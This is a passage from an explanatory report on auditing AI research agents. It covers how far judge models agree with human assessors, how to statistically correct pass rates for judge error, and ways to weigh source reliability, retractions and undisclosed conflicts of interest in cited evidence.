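
Mistakes by both GPT-4o and the human assessors help explain the 56%. An independent person judged 537 of the disagreements afresh. For the pairs that assessors had judged unaided, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. Assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also sometimes marked a sentence as supported when the passage didn't support it at all, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they were relying on memory. GPT-4o failed to distinguish police from security specialists,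 overlooked details at the ends of sentences, and gave "partial support" to passages that only shared a theme with the sentence.

Newer judges mostly did better in 2026 tests, though their results were uneven. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared each of their three judges with two people, who labelled separate samples. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether verbatim quotations supported clinical claims.

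| Study | Judge model | Claims checked by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash | 102 and 101 | 90% and 95% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 102 and 101 | 82% and 94% |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 102 and 101 | 80% and 90% |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 (two people each) | 91% and 89% |

The spread in agreement comes partly from the models and partly from how they were tested. GPT-5.2's agreement differed by 12 points between the two annotators, who had different samples. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since comparing a claim with one short quotation is easier than checking it against the transcript of a whole video. The models erred in different directions. Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient. In one sample, it passed 14 claims that the annotator found unsupported and failed only 6 that the annotator found supported. DeepSeek's model was usually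 stricter than the annotators.

Agreement was also high on legal text. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared its judge with an expert on citations in Chinese legal reports and found an average kappa of 0.82, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That average covers three questions, only one of which is whether the report represents the source faithfully.

### The limit set by human disagreement

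These percentages were calculated against human verdicts, which are often wrong or debatable. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and examined 344 that looked doubtful. They judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. Two annotators reviewed each doubtful example, and their first answers agreed only 52.4% of the time. In some cases the document gave only part of the information. In others, a word had two meanings, or it was unclear whether "1000" was an acceptable rounding of "1000.3".

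Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the judges' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth of nine, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The new ranking may be somewhat unfair to MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues looked for doubtful labels by running four large language models and keeping cases where at least one disagreed with the label and gave convincing reasons. They left those four out of the ranking, but the search was more likely to find labels that large models dispute than ones that MiniCheck disputes. The annotators also saw the models' reasoning before deciding.

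Human disagreement limits how well any judge can score. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. If they made errors independently and equally often on these yes-or-no labels, each was wrong about 6.5% of the time, and a perfect judge would match either of them on only 93% or 94% of claims. Gemini 3 Flash matched one of them on 95%, which is already at that limit. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the two annotators agreed with each other on 91% of pairs, and one of them agreed with the judge at least as often.

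The limit was much lower for Thakur and colleagues' three labels. Even if their independent person had confirmed every verdict on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, that person would have matched the assessors on only about 70% of pairs. A better model can't raise this limit, but clearer rules for borderline cases might, as might having several people label each claim.

### Small dedicated verifiers

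A judge can be a smaller, specialized model. MiniCheck's largest version has seven billion parameters and only compares claims with documents. On Seo and colleagues' corrected examples, it scored 81.2 macro-F1, against 88.7 for o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. The gap was widest on CoverBench, a set of claims that need more complicated reasoning, where MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Seo and colleagues then trained their own small verifier on artificial claims that take several steps to check, and it scored 66.0 on CoverBench.

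Small verifiers usually output a probability, so the auditor has to choose a cutoff. Chaganti used 0.5, then tried cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.7. The share of claims judged supported changed with the cutoff, but showing the writing model more of each source raised it at every cutoff. That result also held with a second small verifier. Another finding, that briefs based on the right papers and briefs based on merely retrieved papers were equally well supported, held only roughly.

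Two judges with similar overall scores may still make different mistakes. Godbole and Jia compared a MiniCheck model, which had an average accuracy of 77.4%, with GPT-4 Turbo, which had 76.2%. On 5 of 14 datasets, both judges rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. On one set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse.

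### Correcting a pass rate for judge error

A judge model applies the same instructions to every claim and doesn't get tired. Its mistakes are consistent too, so a lenient judge will overstate the pass rate on 80,000 claims just as it does on 80. But an auditor who knows how often the judge passes unsupported claims and fails supported ones can correct the rate.

Sensitivity (Se) is the share of supported claims that the judge passes. Specificity (Sp) is the share of unsupported claims that it fails. To estimate both, people label a calibration set of claims that the judge has also labelled. The observed pass rate q then mixes correct passes with mistaken ones, where t is the true rate:

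q = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge passes 60% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The share of claims that are actually supported is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%. In a set of 100 claims, the judge would pass 45 of the 50 supported ones and 15 of the 50 unsupported ones, which adds up to the 60 it passed.

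The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the calibration. If the 0.70 came from a judge that correctly marked 35 of 50 unsupported claims as unsupported, its 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.81. The true rate could then be anywhere from 35% to 58%, even if the other two numbers were known exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which claims people should label to narrow that interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, as it is for a judge that does little better than guessing.

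The formula also requires both error rates to be measured in the same unit as the pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that monitors transaction agents, notes that its sensitivity figure counts types of fault, while the rate it would correct counts conversation turns. By the same reasoning, error rates for single claims can't correct the share of reports in which every claim has support. And the formula can't recover how many faults a judge missed if the judge flagged none, as happened in the paper's main case.

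Correcting a judge model's estimate with error rates measured on different text can make the estimate less accurate. Godbole and Jia measured a MiniCheck model's error rates on one system's output, then used them to correct the estimated share of unsupported claims for five other systems. The table gives the average error of that estimate, in percentage points.

| Type of text | No correction | Corrected by the formula | Cutoff adjusted instead |
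|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses from Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula helped in only one of the four cases. It did the most harm when the calibration text came from the system with the fewest errors, because that text contained too few unsupported claims to measure specificity. Adjusting the judge's cutoff until its rate matched the human rate worked every time, but this requires a judge that gives a score.

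How an auditor selects the calibration claims also matters. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello balanced their samples between claims that Gemini 3 Flash had passed and claims it had failed. In one sample, the model had wrongly failed 5 of 55 supported claims, or 9%. But if a judge fails 500 claims in a full collection of 10,000, and a tenth of those failures are mistakes, it has wrongly failed 50 of some 9,550 supported claims, or about 0.5%. Using the 9% in the formula would badly distort the result. An auditor can avoid this by drawing a random sample, or by weighting a balanced sample to match the real proportions of passed and failed claims.

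*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes the PPI++ method, which starts from the human pass rate on the calibration set and adds a correction based on the judge's pass rates. In its simplest form, if people pass 48% of the calibration claims, and the judge passes 58% of those claims and 60% of the whole collection, the estimate is 48% + (60% − 58%) = 50%. PPI++ doesn't divide by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a weak judge harms the estimate less.

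### Judges from the writer's own family

Godbole and Jia found that a judge can err more often on some writing models than on others. On recent news, GPT-4 Turbo misestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but by only 0.8 for large ones. A single calibration reused for several writing models may therefore be wrong for some of them.

A judge from the same model family as the writer may be especially misleading. If the writer mistakes the 30% target in the hospital plan for a measured result, a judge trained on much the same data could make the same mistake and pass the claim. A specificity measured on another company's model would not reveal this problem. Onweller and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may favor text like its own. Ding and colleagues note that in 2023 the developers of ChemCrow, the chemistry agent, found GPT-4 unreliable at evaluating its own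 results.

The evidence on citations is less clear. When Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-5's deep research mode scored highest on citation accuracy, but its web search scored lowest. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people about Gemini 2.5 Pro's claims more often than either outside judge did, although its own verdicts had determined the samples. Models from different companies can also share errors. On Thakur and colleagues' disputed pairs, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors. Choosing a judge from another family is an easy precaution, but agreement between two models is not independent confirmation.

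### Ranking systems, estimating rates and clearing single claims

The evidence for judge models is strongest when they are used to rank systems. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and human assessors ranked the submissions similarly (Kendall's tau was above 0.79, which means they agreed on the order of about nine in ten pairs). They agreed much less often on individual verdicts, but leniency that raises every score by a similar amount doesn't change the order. Godbole and Jia report that their two best judges got 20% and 26% of comparisons between systems wrong. In each of these errors, the judge either found a clear difference where people found none or missed one that people found. No judge reversed a clear difference. A wide gap between two systems' scores is therefore probably real, but a narrow one needs human checking.

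A rate is harder to get right. With half credit for partial support, the TREC sentences score 53% overall on the assessors' labels and 64% on GPT-4o's. An auditor who wants to publish such a figure needs human labels from the same collection. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example to follow, although its judge decided whether two reviewers of a paper had made the same point. It measured the judge's sensitivity on 70 pairs and specificity on 94, and included the uncertainty in both when calculating its final intervals. It also says that nobody had tested whether those error rates hold for pairs of human reviewers, which the calibration set left out.

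The evidence for trusting a judge model is weakest when it is used to clear a single claim. In the worked example, 15 of the 60 claims the judge passes are unsupported, so a reader who trusts a pass is wrong one time in four. Short quotations reduce this risk. In *Verifiable by Construction*, both annotators agreed with all 30 of the judge's "fully supported" verdicts, though with 30 cases the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

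A quotation also makes the judge's work quick to check. A program can confirm that the words appear in the document, and a person can read them with the surrounding sentences in well under four minutes. That person should decide before seeing the judge's verdict, because Thakur and colleagues' assessors agreed with the judge model more often when they saw its verdict first. The judge should also look for the passage that counts most strongly against the claim.

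## Is the source itself a good reason to believe the claim?

A judge model that compares claims with passages would accept either the audit office's evaluation of the invented hospital scheme or the software vendor's brochure as support for the claim that waits fell by 30%, because both state it. But whether a reader should believe a passage depends on facts that may not be in it, such as who wrote it, how they knew, and what they stood to gain.

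*GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan et al., 2026), a study of how language models rank products, argues that text alone can't settle whether its source is a good reason to believe a claim. Suppose two sellers publish identical product descriptions, but only one has test results supporting the specifications. A program that sees only the descriptions has to give both the same score. A dishonest seller also has an advantage, because an honest one can list only the specifications the product has.

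In one experiment, models ranked five products after details were added to product descriptions. Unsupported details raised a product's rank by about 0.3 places on average in one model, but the effect was marginal in a second and absent in a third. Any program that reads only the text has no way to tell a true description from an identical false one.

### Reliable for which claim?

A source's reliability depends on the claim it is cited for. A company's web page is good evidence of what the company announced but weak evidence that its product works.

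| Claim that cites the brochure | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|
| "The vendor advertises a 30% cut in waits." | Very good, since the brochure is the advertisement |
| "The software costs €40,000 a year." | Good, since customers would soon notice a false price |
| "The software failed at two hospitals." | Good, since the firm would rather not admit it |
| "The scheme cut waits by 30%." | Weak, since the firm profits if readers believe it |

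Probability theory gives a way to express the difference. What matters is how much more likely the source is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(source states it, if true) / P(source states it, if false)

Suppose there are 200 schemes like this one, and that waits fell by 30% in 100 of them. An audit office reports that fall for 80 of the 100 schemes where it happened and, by mistake, for 20 of the 100 where it didn't. The office is therefore four times as likely to report the fall when it happened as when it didn't (a ratio of 80% to 20%). Waits really fell by 30% in 80 of the 100 schemes with a favorable report, so a reader who began with even odds should now be 80% confident.

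The vendors' brochures advertise the fall for 90 of the schemes where it happened and 75 of those where it didn't, a ratio of only 1.2. Of the 165 schemes with such a brochure, 90 achieved the fall, so the reader's confidence rises from 50% to about 55%. The vendors reported more of the true successes than the audit office did, but their brochures are weaker evidence because the vendors would probably have made much the same claim even if the fall hadn't happened.

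How likely the claim seemed beforehand also matters. If the reader first gave the claim only a 10% chance of being true, the audit office's report would raise that to about 31%. A surprising claim therefore needs a better source than an ordinary claim does.

Nobody knows these ratios precisely for a real source, so an auditor who wrote "4" beside a citation would be inventing the number. The formula is more useful as a reminder to ask whether the author would have written the same sentence if the claim were false.

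### Why ten pages can count as one

Research reports often cite several pages for one claim. Several pages are stronger evidence than one if they come from people who investigated separately, because the likelihood ratios then multiply. Two independent evaluations with a ratio of 4 each give a combined ratio of 16.

But suppose ten news sites copied the 30% figure from the audit office's press release without checking it. They would have copied a wrong figure just as readily, so each copy has a ratio of 1 once we know about the original.

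| Evidence | Combined ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 4 | 80% |
| One evaluation and ten pages that copied it | 4 | 80% |
| Two independent evaluations | 16 | 94% |
| Ten independent sources, each as weak as the brochure | 6.2 | 86% |

The copies add a little evidence if the copiers do some checking. If each of the ten copiers independently had a 1% chance of catching a false figure, the reader's confidence would rise from 80% to only about 82%.

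Agents may be especially easy to mislead with repeated copies of one source. According to *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), agents tested on the benchmark DeepHalluBench favored evidence they met early or repeatedly. An agent that finds the same press release on ten sites may therefore give its claim more weight, even though only one organization did any measuring.

Xia and colleagues rate the independence of evidence from 0 to 4, based on its distance from the publisher of the claim. A seller's own assertion scores 0, affiliated or advertorial material 2, buyers' reviews 3, and a check in an official certification registry 4. This is a useful start, but an independent source may not be competent to judge the claim. For example, a buyer with no connection to a soap company may be unable to tell whether its soap is organic.

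A document can also look more independent of the party making the claim than it is. Xia and colleagues cite Truly Organic, a company that altered another firm's organic certificate to pass it off as its own and settled with the US Federal Trade Commission for $1.7 million. A copy of the certificate on the company's site would have looked like independent evidence, but a search of the registry might have exposed the alteration.

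One measure in *Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for complex research questions, checks for the opposite problem, where a single reference makes up a disproportionate share of a report's citations. It would flag a report that cites the evaluation ten times, but it could miss one that cites ten copies of the press release, even though the copies all contain the same evidence. To detect the copies, an auditor has to trace each page to its source, at least for the most important claims.

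Choosing among studies can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 teams studied a treatment that doesn't work, and each had a 5% chance of a false positive. There is a 64% chance that at least one team got one. If an agent looks only for a study that supports its sentence, finding one is weak evidence, because it would probably have found one anyway. Even if a treatment that worked were certain to produce a positive study, the agent would be only about 1.6 times (1/0.64) as likely to find one for a treatment that works as for one that doesn't.

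To select studies fairly, an agent must first find most of the relevant ones. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), chatbots asked for primary studies on medical questions found an average of 39% of the relevant ones. ChatGPT did best, finding 63%, and listed about 16 studies per answer, compared with about four for Gemini. A list of four can misrepresent the evidence as a whole even if every study on it is sound.

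### What rating systems rate

People judged sources systematically long before AI systems began citing them. The existing methods differ mainly in what they attach the rating to.

The Admiralty system, which NATO forces use for intelligence reports, grades the source and the information separately. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if nobody can judge it yet. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if it cannot be judged. An analyst can therefore record that a usually reliable source has reported something doubtful, or that an unreliable one has reported something other sources confirm.

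In medicine, reviewers can use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome, such as deaths or waiting times, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and observational evidence usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are open to bias, disagree with one another, address a somewhat different question or have too few participants, or if negative results seem to have gone unpublished. They can also raise it, for instance if the effect is very large.

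Wikipedia's editors keep a list of publications whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Some publications are rated differently by subject, so a magazine may count as reliable on films but not on politics. Commercial services such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check rate whole news sites.

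| System | What it rates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Admiralty | The source and the piece of information, separately | That two confirming sources copied each other |
| GRADE | All the studies on one outcome | Studies the reviewers didn't find |
| Wikipedia's list | A publication, sometimes by subject | A bad article in a good publication |
| Commercial ratings | A news site | Most documents that aren't news |

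Rating a source by its publisher can miss problems with an individual paper. When a good journal retracts a paper, the journal keeps its reputation and the paper usually stays online with a notice, so a program that looks up only the journal or the web address would still accept it. PubMed Central has a US government address, but its articles come from thousands of journals, so the address is almost no help in judging whether a particular article is sound.

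GRADE avoids this because reviewers read the studies, but that can take a team months. It also doesn't help with a claim such as the date the hospital scheme began. For ordinary facts, the Admiralty system's two grades come closest to what an auditor needs, provided they base the letter on the source's reliability for that kind of claim, not its reliability in general.

Newer benchmarks try to automate such ratings. *ICBCBench* (2026), which tests financial research agents, sorts web addresses into four tiers, with official institutions and leading financial outlets at the top. It combines the tier with a score for how recent the document is:

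recency = e<sup>−α × age in days</sup>

The constant α sets how quickly the score falls. If the score halved every year, a two-year-old document would score 0.25. That low score makes sense for a claim about a current share price, but not for a claim about what a company reported two years ago, for which the old report is the best source.

### How credible are the sources AI systems cite?

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) measured both the credibility of the assistants' sources and how well those sources supported the answers. They took 100 claims that fact-checking organizations had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war between Russia and Ukraine, and local issues. They reworded the claims so that the assistants wouldn't simply find the original fact-checks.

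The researchers then put each claim to four assistants through their public websites. They wrote some prompts as if from a fact-checker and others as if from someone who already believed the claim. They held 600 conversations with each assistant.

The researchers rated the cited sites with Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers about 8,000 domains, and added their own categories for other sites. They counted government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, and excluded unrated sites from the credibility rates. To check whether the cited pages supported the answers, they split the answers into single statements and had a judge model compare each statement with extracts from those pages, separately for credible and non-credible sources.

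| Assistant | Cited sources that are credible | Cited sources that are not credible | Statements supported by any cited source | Statements supported by a credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

GPT-5 had more supported statements than GPT-4o but fewer with support from a credible source, so which assistant ranks higher depends on whether the audit includes reliability. For GPT-5, the last two columns differ by nine percentage points. Non-credible sources supported only 1.4% of its statements, so most of that difference presumably comes from sites with mixed ratings or no rating.

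The last two columns are not fully consistent. On health claims, 77.3% of Qwen Chat's statements were supported by any source but 80.8% were supported by a credible one, which is impossible if both figures describe the same checks. The judge probably saw different extracts each time, so a gap of two or three points may not reflect a real difference.

Low averages can also hide serious failures. Qwen Chat rarely cited a non-credible source, but in the answers where it did, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements. About 15% of GPT-5's conversations cited at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5% of Perplexity's, partly because GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation and Perplexity only six. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

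GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those, 86% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70% in the rest. The mode may have helped, but GPT-5 selected when to use it, so the questions in those conversations may also have differed from the others.

These results probably look better than they would for ordinary research questions, such as one about outpatient software, that fact-checkers haven't already answered. Every claim here already had a published debunking, and fact-checking sites made up between 16% and 35% of the citations.

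### News sites and everything else

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used questions that real users had asked while comparing AI search systems on a public website between March and May 2025. The answers contained about 366,000 citations, and 9% of them led to news outlets. Among the news citations with a quality rating, 96% of those from OpenAI's models led to high-quality outlets, compared with 92% for Google's and 90% for Perplexity's.

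The news citations were also highly concentrated. Twenty outlets accounted for 67% of OpenAI's news citations, compared with 32% of Google's and 29% of Perplexity's. Reuters received 23% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press another 12%. Both are news agencies that supply stories to other outlets. Citing an agency directly is often better than citing a newspaper that reprinted its story, but a report that cites both the original and the reprint may have only one source.

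Users didn't seem to prefer answers that cited better sources. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. Neither the quality ratings nor the political leaning of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect on the choice. If developers train their systems only on such preferences, the training will do little to make the systems choose reliable sources.

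The other 91% of citations are harder to rate. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains, and 59% of those domains appeared only once. A list of rated publishers is unlikely to cover most of these domains.

They then ran Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on the 19,154 pages from which they could extract text, and it classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot (28%), followed by Gemini (15%), Perplexity (9%) and ChatGPT (7%). These percentages don't quite match the published counts, so the order of the lower three is less certain than Copilot's lead.

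False alarms are unlikely to explain the 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts that people wrote before 2022. Its true false-alarm rate on such texts could still be about 1.5%, but that would account for fewer than 300 of the 3,056 flagged pages. It also missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, so the real share could be higher. Less is known about how it performs on government or company pages.

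Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that an AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong. The auditor's problem is finding out whether anybody checked it. The researchers searched 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had helped to write them and found none. If a model wrote a page from memory and nobody reviewed it, the page adds little to what the agent's own model might have written without a source. One site with 28 flagged pages, factually.co, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". A research agent that cites it may be relying on another AI system's report, with the evidence at least one step further back.

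Agents can also retrieve and cite pages planted to mislead them. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single plausible but false document can change a deep research agent's conclusion.

### Retracted papers

A retraction is one of the few facts about reliability that a program can look up, because publishers announce retractions and the Retraction Watch database collects them. AI tools still miss many retractions.

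Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools in the summer of 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted articles and five that journals had retracted very recently. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why.

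ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for researchers, didn't do so for any. In the overviews and lists, the tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 articles without a warning. Answers also changed between attempts. When the team repeated its questions, about a quarter of Consensus's answers received a different mark.

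Fifteen articles are too few to rank the tools closely. The marking was also strict, since an answer that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. That seems right for a literature review, because many heavily criticized papers have not been retracted.

A tool can also avoid a retracted paper by failing to find it. *AI misuse of retracted literature* posed 93 questions, each based on a retracted article about stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek only one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind the question, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect weak search rather than careful filtering.

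Without a search tool, models usually fail to recognise retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Each model claimed in more than 80% of cases that the article had not been retracted. The models wrongly declared a retraction for only 28 of 34,070 sound articles judged by title and abstract. The few warnings they give are therefore worth following up, but the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that an article has not been retracted.

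*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for this problem:

retraction score = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

A report with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.975. The paper describing the score acknowledges that high scores will be normal, because most subjects have few retracted papers. The score also gives every citation equal weight, so it stays at 0.975 even if the report's main conclusion depends on the retracted paper. It rightly doesn't count neutral mentions, because a retracted paper is a good source for the claim that its authors once reported a certain result.

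### Why studies of source quality disagree

In Vykopal and colleagues' study, Perplexity had the most credible sources and GPT-5 the least credible. But *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources of 12 systems on 100 questions and ranked GPT-5 first and Perplexity's Sonar Pro among the bottom three.

SourceBench, by Jin and colleagues, included shopping advice and questions from the forum Quora, whereas Vykopal and colleagues used only debunked claims. The two studies probably also tested different Perplexity models. More fundamentally, Vykopal and colleagues rated whole sites, while SourceBench rates individual pages.

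It gives each page eight scores from 1 to 5. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five concern how recent the page is, who owns it, who wrote it, how well regarded its domain is and how clear its layout is. The overall score weights the content ratings more heavily than the others, by 3 to 2. Perplexity lost the most on neutrality, where it scored 3.62 and GPT-5 scored 4.55.

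Relevance and layout affect whether a page is useful but have little to do with whether it is true, so a clear, relevant page would score points for both even if it were false. The accuracy score has a different problem, which is that a judge model that could reliably tell whether a page was accurate would hardly need to consider who wrote it. For a reliability audit, the ratings for author and owner are probably more useful than the overall score.

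The scores come from a judge model that the team adjusted using 45 pages graded by two students. On those pages, the model's scores differed from the students' by an average of 0.37 points for accuracy and 0.91 for recency. Its errors may be larger on new pages, because its examples came from the same 45 pages.

A DeepSeek model without step-by-step reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with a worse one. Developers may therefore be able to improve an agent's sources more cheaply with better search results than with a better model.

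### Relationships the answer leaves out

One of SourceBench's authors works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third among the 12 systems. The paper gives this affiliation on its first page, but an AI-written report could recommend Gensee's tool and cite SourceBench for the tool's high ranking without mentioning the connection. The citation would be real and the passage would support the claim, but the reader wouldn't know about a connection that might affect how much to trust the claim.

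Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, specify how to record such cases. An auditor looks at the question, the source and the answer together and decides whether four conditions hold:

- **Relationship (I):** the source has a relationship to the thing the question is about.
- **Adoption (A):** the answer adopts the source's claim as its own.
- **Materiality (M):** the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim.
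- **Disclosure (D):** the answer adequately discloses the relationship.

Each condition gets a 1 for yes, a 0 for no or a U for unresolved. If none is U, the verdict is

omission = I × A × M × (1 − D)

The result is 1 only if the first three conditions hold and the answer doesn't disclose the relationship. If any condition is U, the verdict is unresolved. The hospital brochure shows how this works.

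| Sentence citing the brochure | I | A | M | D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The scheme cut waits by 30%." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Omission |
| "The scheme cut waits by 30%, according to the firm that sold its software." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No omission |
| "The software sends reminders by text." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No omission |
| "The scheme cut waits by 30%", from an unsigned copy of the brochure on another site | U | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unresolved |

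In the last row, the auditor can't tell who runs the other site. Zhou and colleagues' list of source roles includes "no observed relation", for when the auditor has searched in the prescribed way and found no tie. They don't allow auditors to treat that result as evidence of independence, as many audits would.

The rule is stricter than necessary. If the auditor has established that no relationship exists, there can't be an omission, whatever the other three answers are. The specification still returns "unresolved" if one of them is missing, because it requires a complete record. It settles only 16 of the 81 possible combinations of answers, while a rule that stopped at the first decisive answer would settle 66. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and don't claim that their choice is always better.

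The team tested the specification with a program that checks records. The program gave the expected verdict for all 81 combinations and rejected all 192 records that the team had deliberately damaged, which shows that it follows the specification. Because the team wrote the test records and supplied the judgments, the results don't show how accurately a person or model could find undisclosed relationships in real answers. The results also don't show how common undisclosed relationships are, or whether disclosing them helps readers.

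Materiality may be the hardest condition to apply. In the Gensee example, one auditor might think an author's job at the company clearly matters, while another might see little sign of favoritism because the paper ranks two competitors higher. Zhou and colleagues say the specification will need revising if annotators can't apply this condition consistently.

### Whose judgment is it?

Some people object to reliability ratings altogether. A rating of a news site reflects its maker's views of good journalism, and anyone who relies on the rating in an audit adopts those views, often without telling the reader. Vykopal and colleagues warn that the ratings they used may carry regional or cultural bias.

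Their own figures suggest that the rating service's coverage is a problem. On local claims, where many sources weren't in English, cited sources supported 83% of GPT-5's statements, but sources rated credible supported only 64%. The local sources may have been less reliable, or the service may never have examined many of them, in which case even a good local newspaper would not have counted as credible.

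Differences in political leaning are harder to explain. Yang found that between 15% and 26% of news citations led to left-leaning outlets, depending on the provider, and about 1% or fewer to right-leaning ones. The leaning scores were based on which American voters shared each outlet on Twitter. The gap may exist because AI search systems favor one side, or because right-leaning outlets are less reliable on average. The people who rate reliability may also share a political outlook. Yang took his quality ratings from an earlier study that combined several sets of ratings, which reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks but can't remove a bias they all share.

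The problem remains if an audit leaves out reliability, because the audit then treats a brochure and an evaluation as equally good sources. An auditor can do better by recording the grounds for a reliability rating and letting the reader weigh them.

| What the auditor records | Evaluation | Brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it | The public audit office | The firm that sold the booking software |
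| How they knew | They compared hospitals inside and outside the scheme | The brochure gives no method |
| Known interest in the claim | None found | The firm earns money if readers believe it |
| Independent confirmation | None found | The evaluation |
| Corrections or retractions | None found on the date of the check | None found on the date of the check |

Most people could agree on these entries even if they disagreed about how much to trust audit offices. A reader who thinks the office is too close to the government can see which entry to question and give its evaluation less weight.

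The reply has limits. Somebody still has to decide which grounds to record, and an auditor who never asks about funding will never record a conflict of interest. A reader with 80 citations to check also wants verdicts rather than 80 tables, and a benchmark needs a number, which is one reason most benchmarks leave reliability out. An auditor can give a verdict as well, as long as the auditor keeps the grounds next to it and specifies which claim it applies to. A reader can dispute "weak evidence that the scheme worked", whereas "low-quality source" would wrongly count against the brochure even when a report cites it for the price.

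## Which links do existing benchmarks and audits test?

Ding and colleagues state in their August 2026 survey that no current benchmark audits the whole grounding chain, and that for deep research agents such evidence "exists only in fragments". This claim closes a paragraph about three benchmarks from 2025. One of them, BrowseComp, scores short factual answers, so it has no cited reports to audit. The claim needs to be tested against a wider and newer set of benchmarks.

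The other two benchmarks in that paragraph, DeepResearch Bench (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and ReportBench (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), do score cited reports. Three audits from earlier sections also belong in the comparison: DeepTRACE (Venkit and colleagues), Onweller and colleagues' test of 14 models, and Vykopal and colleagues' study of chat assistants.

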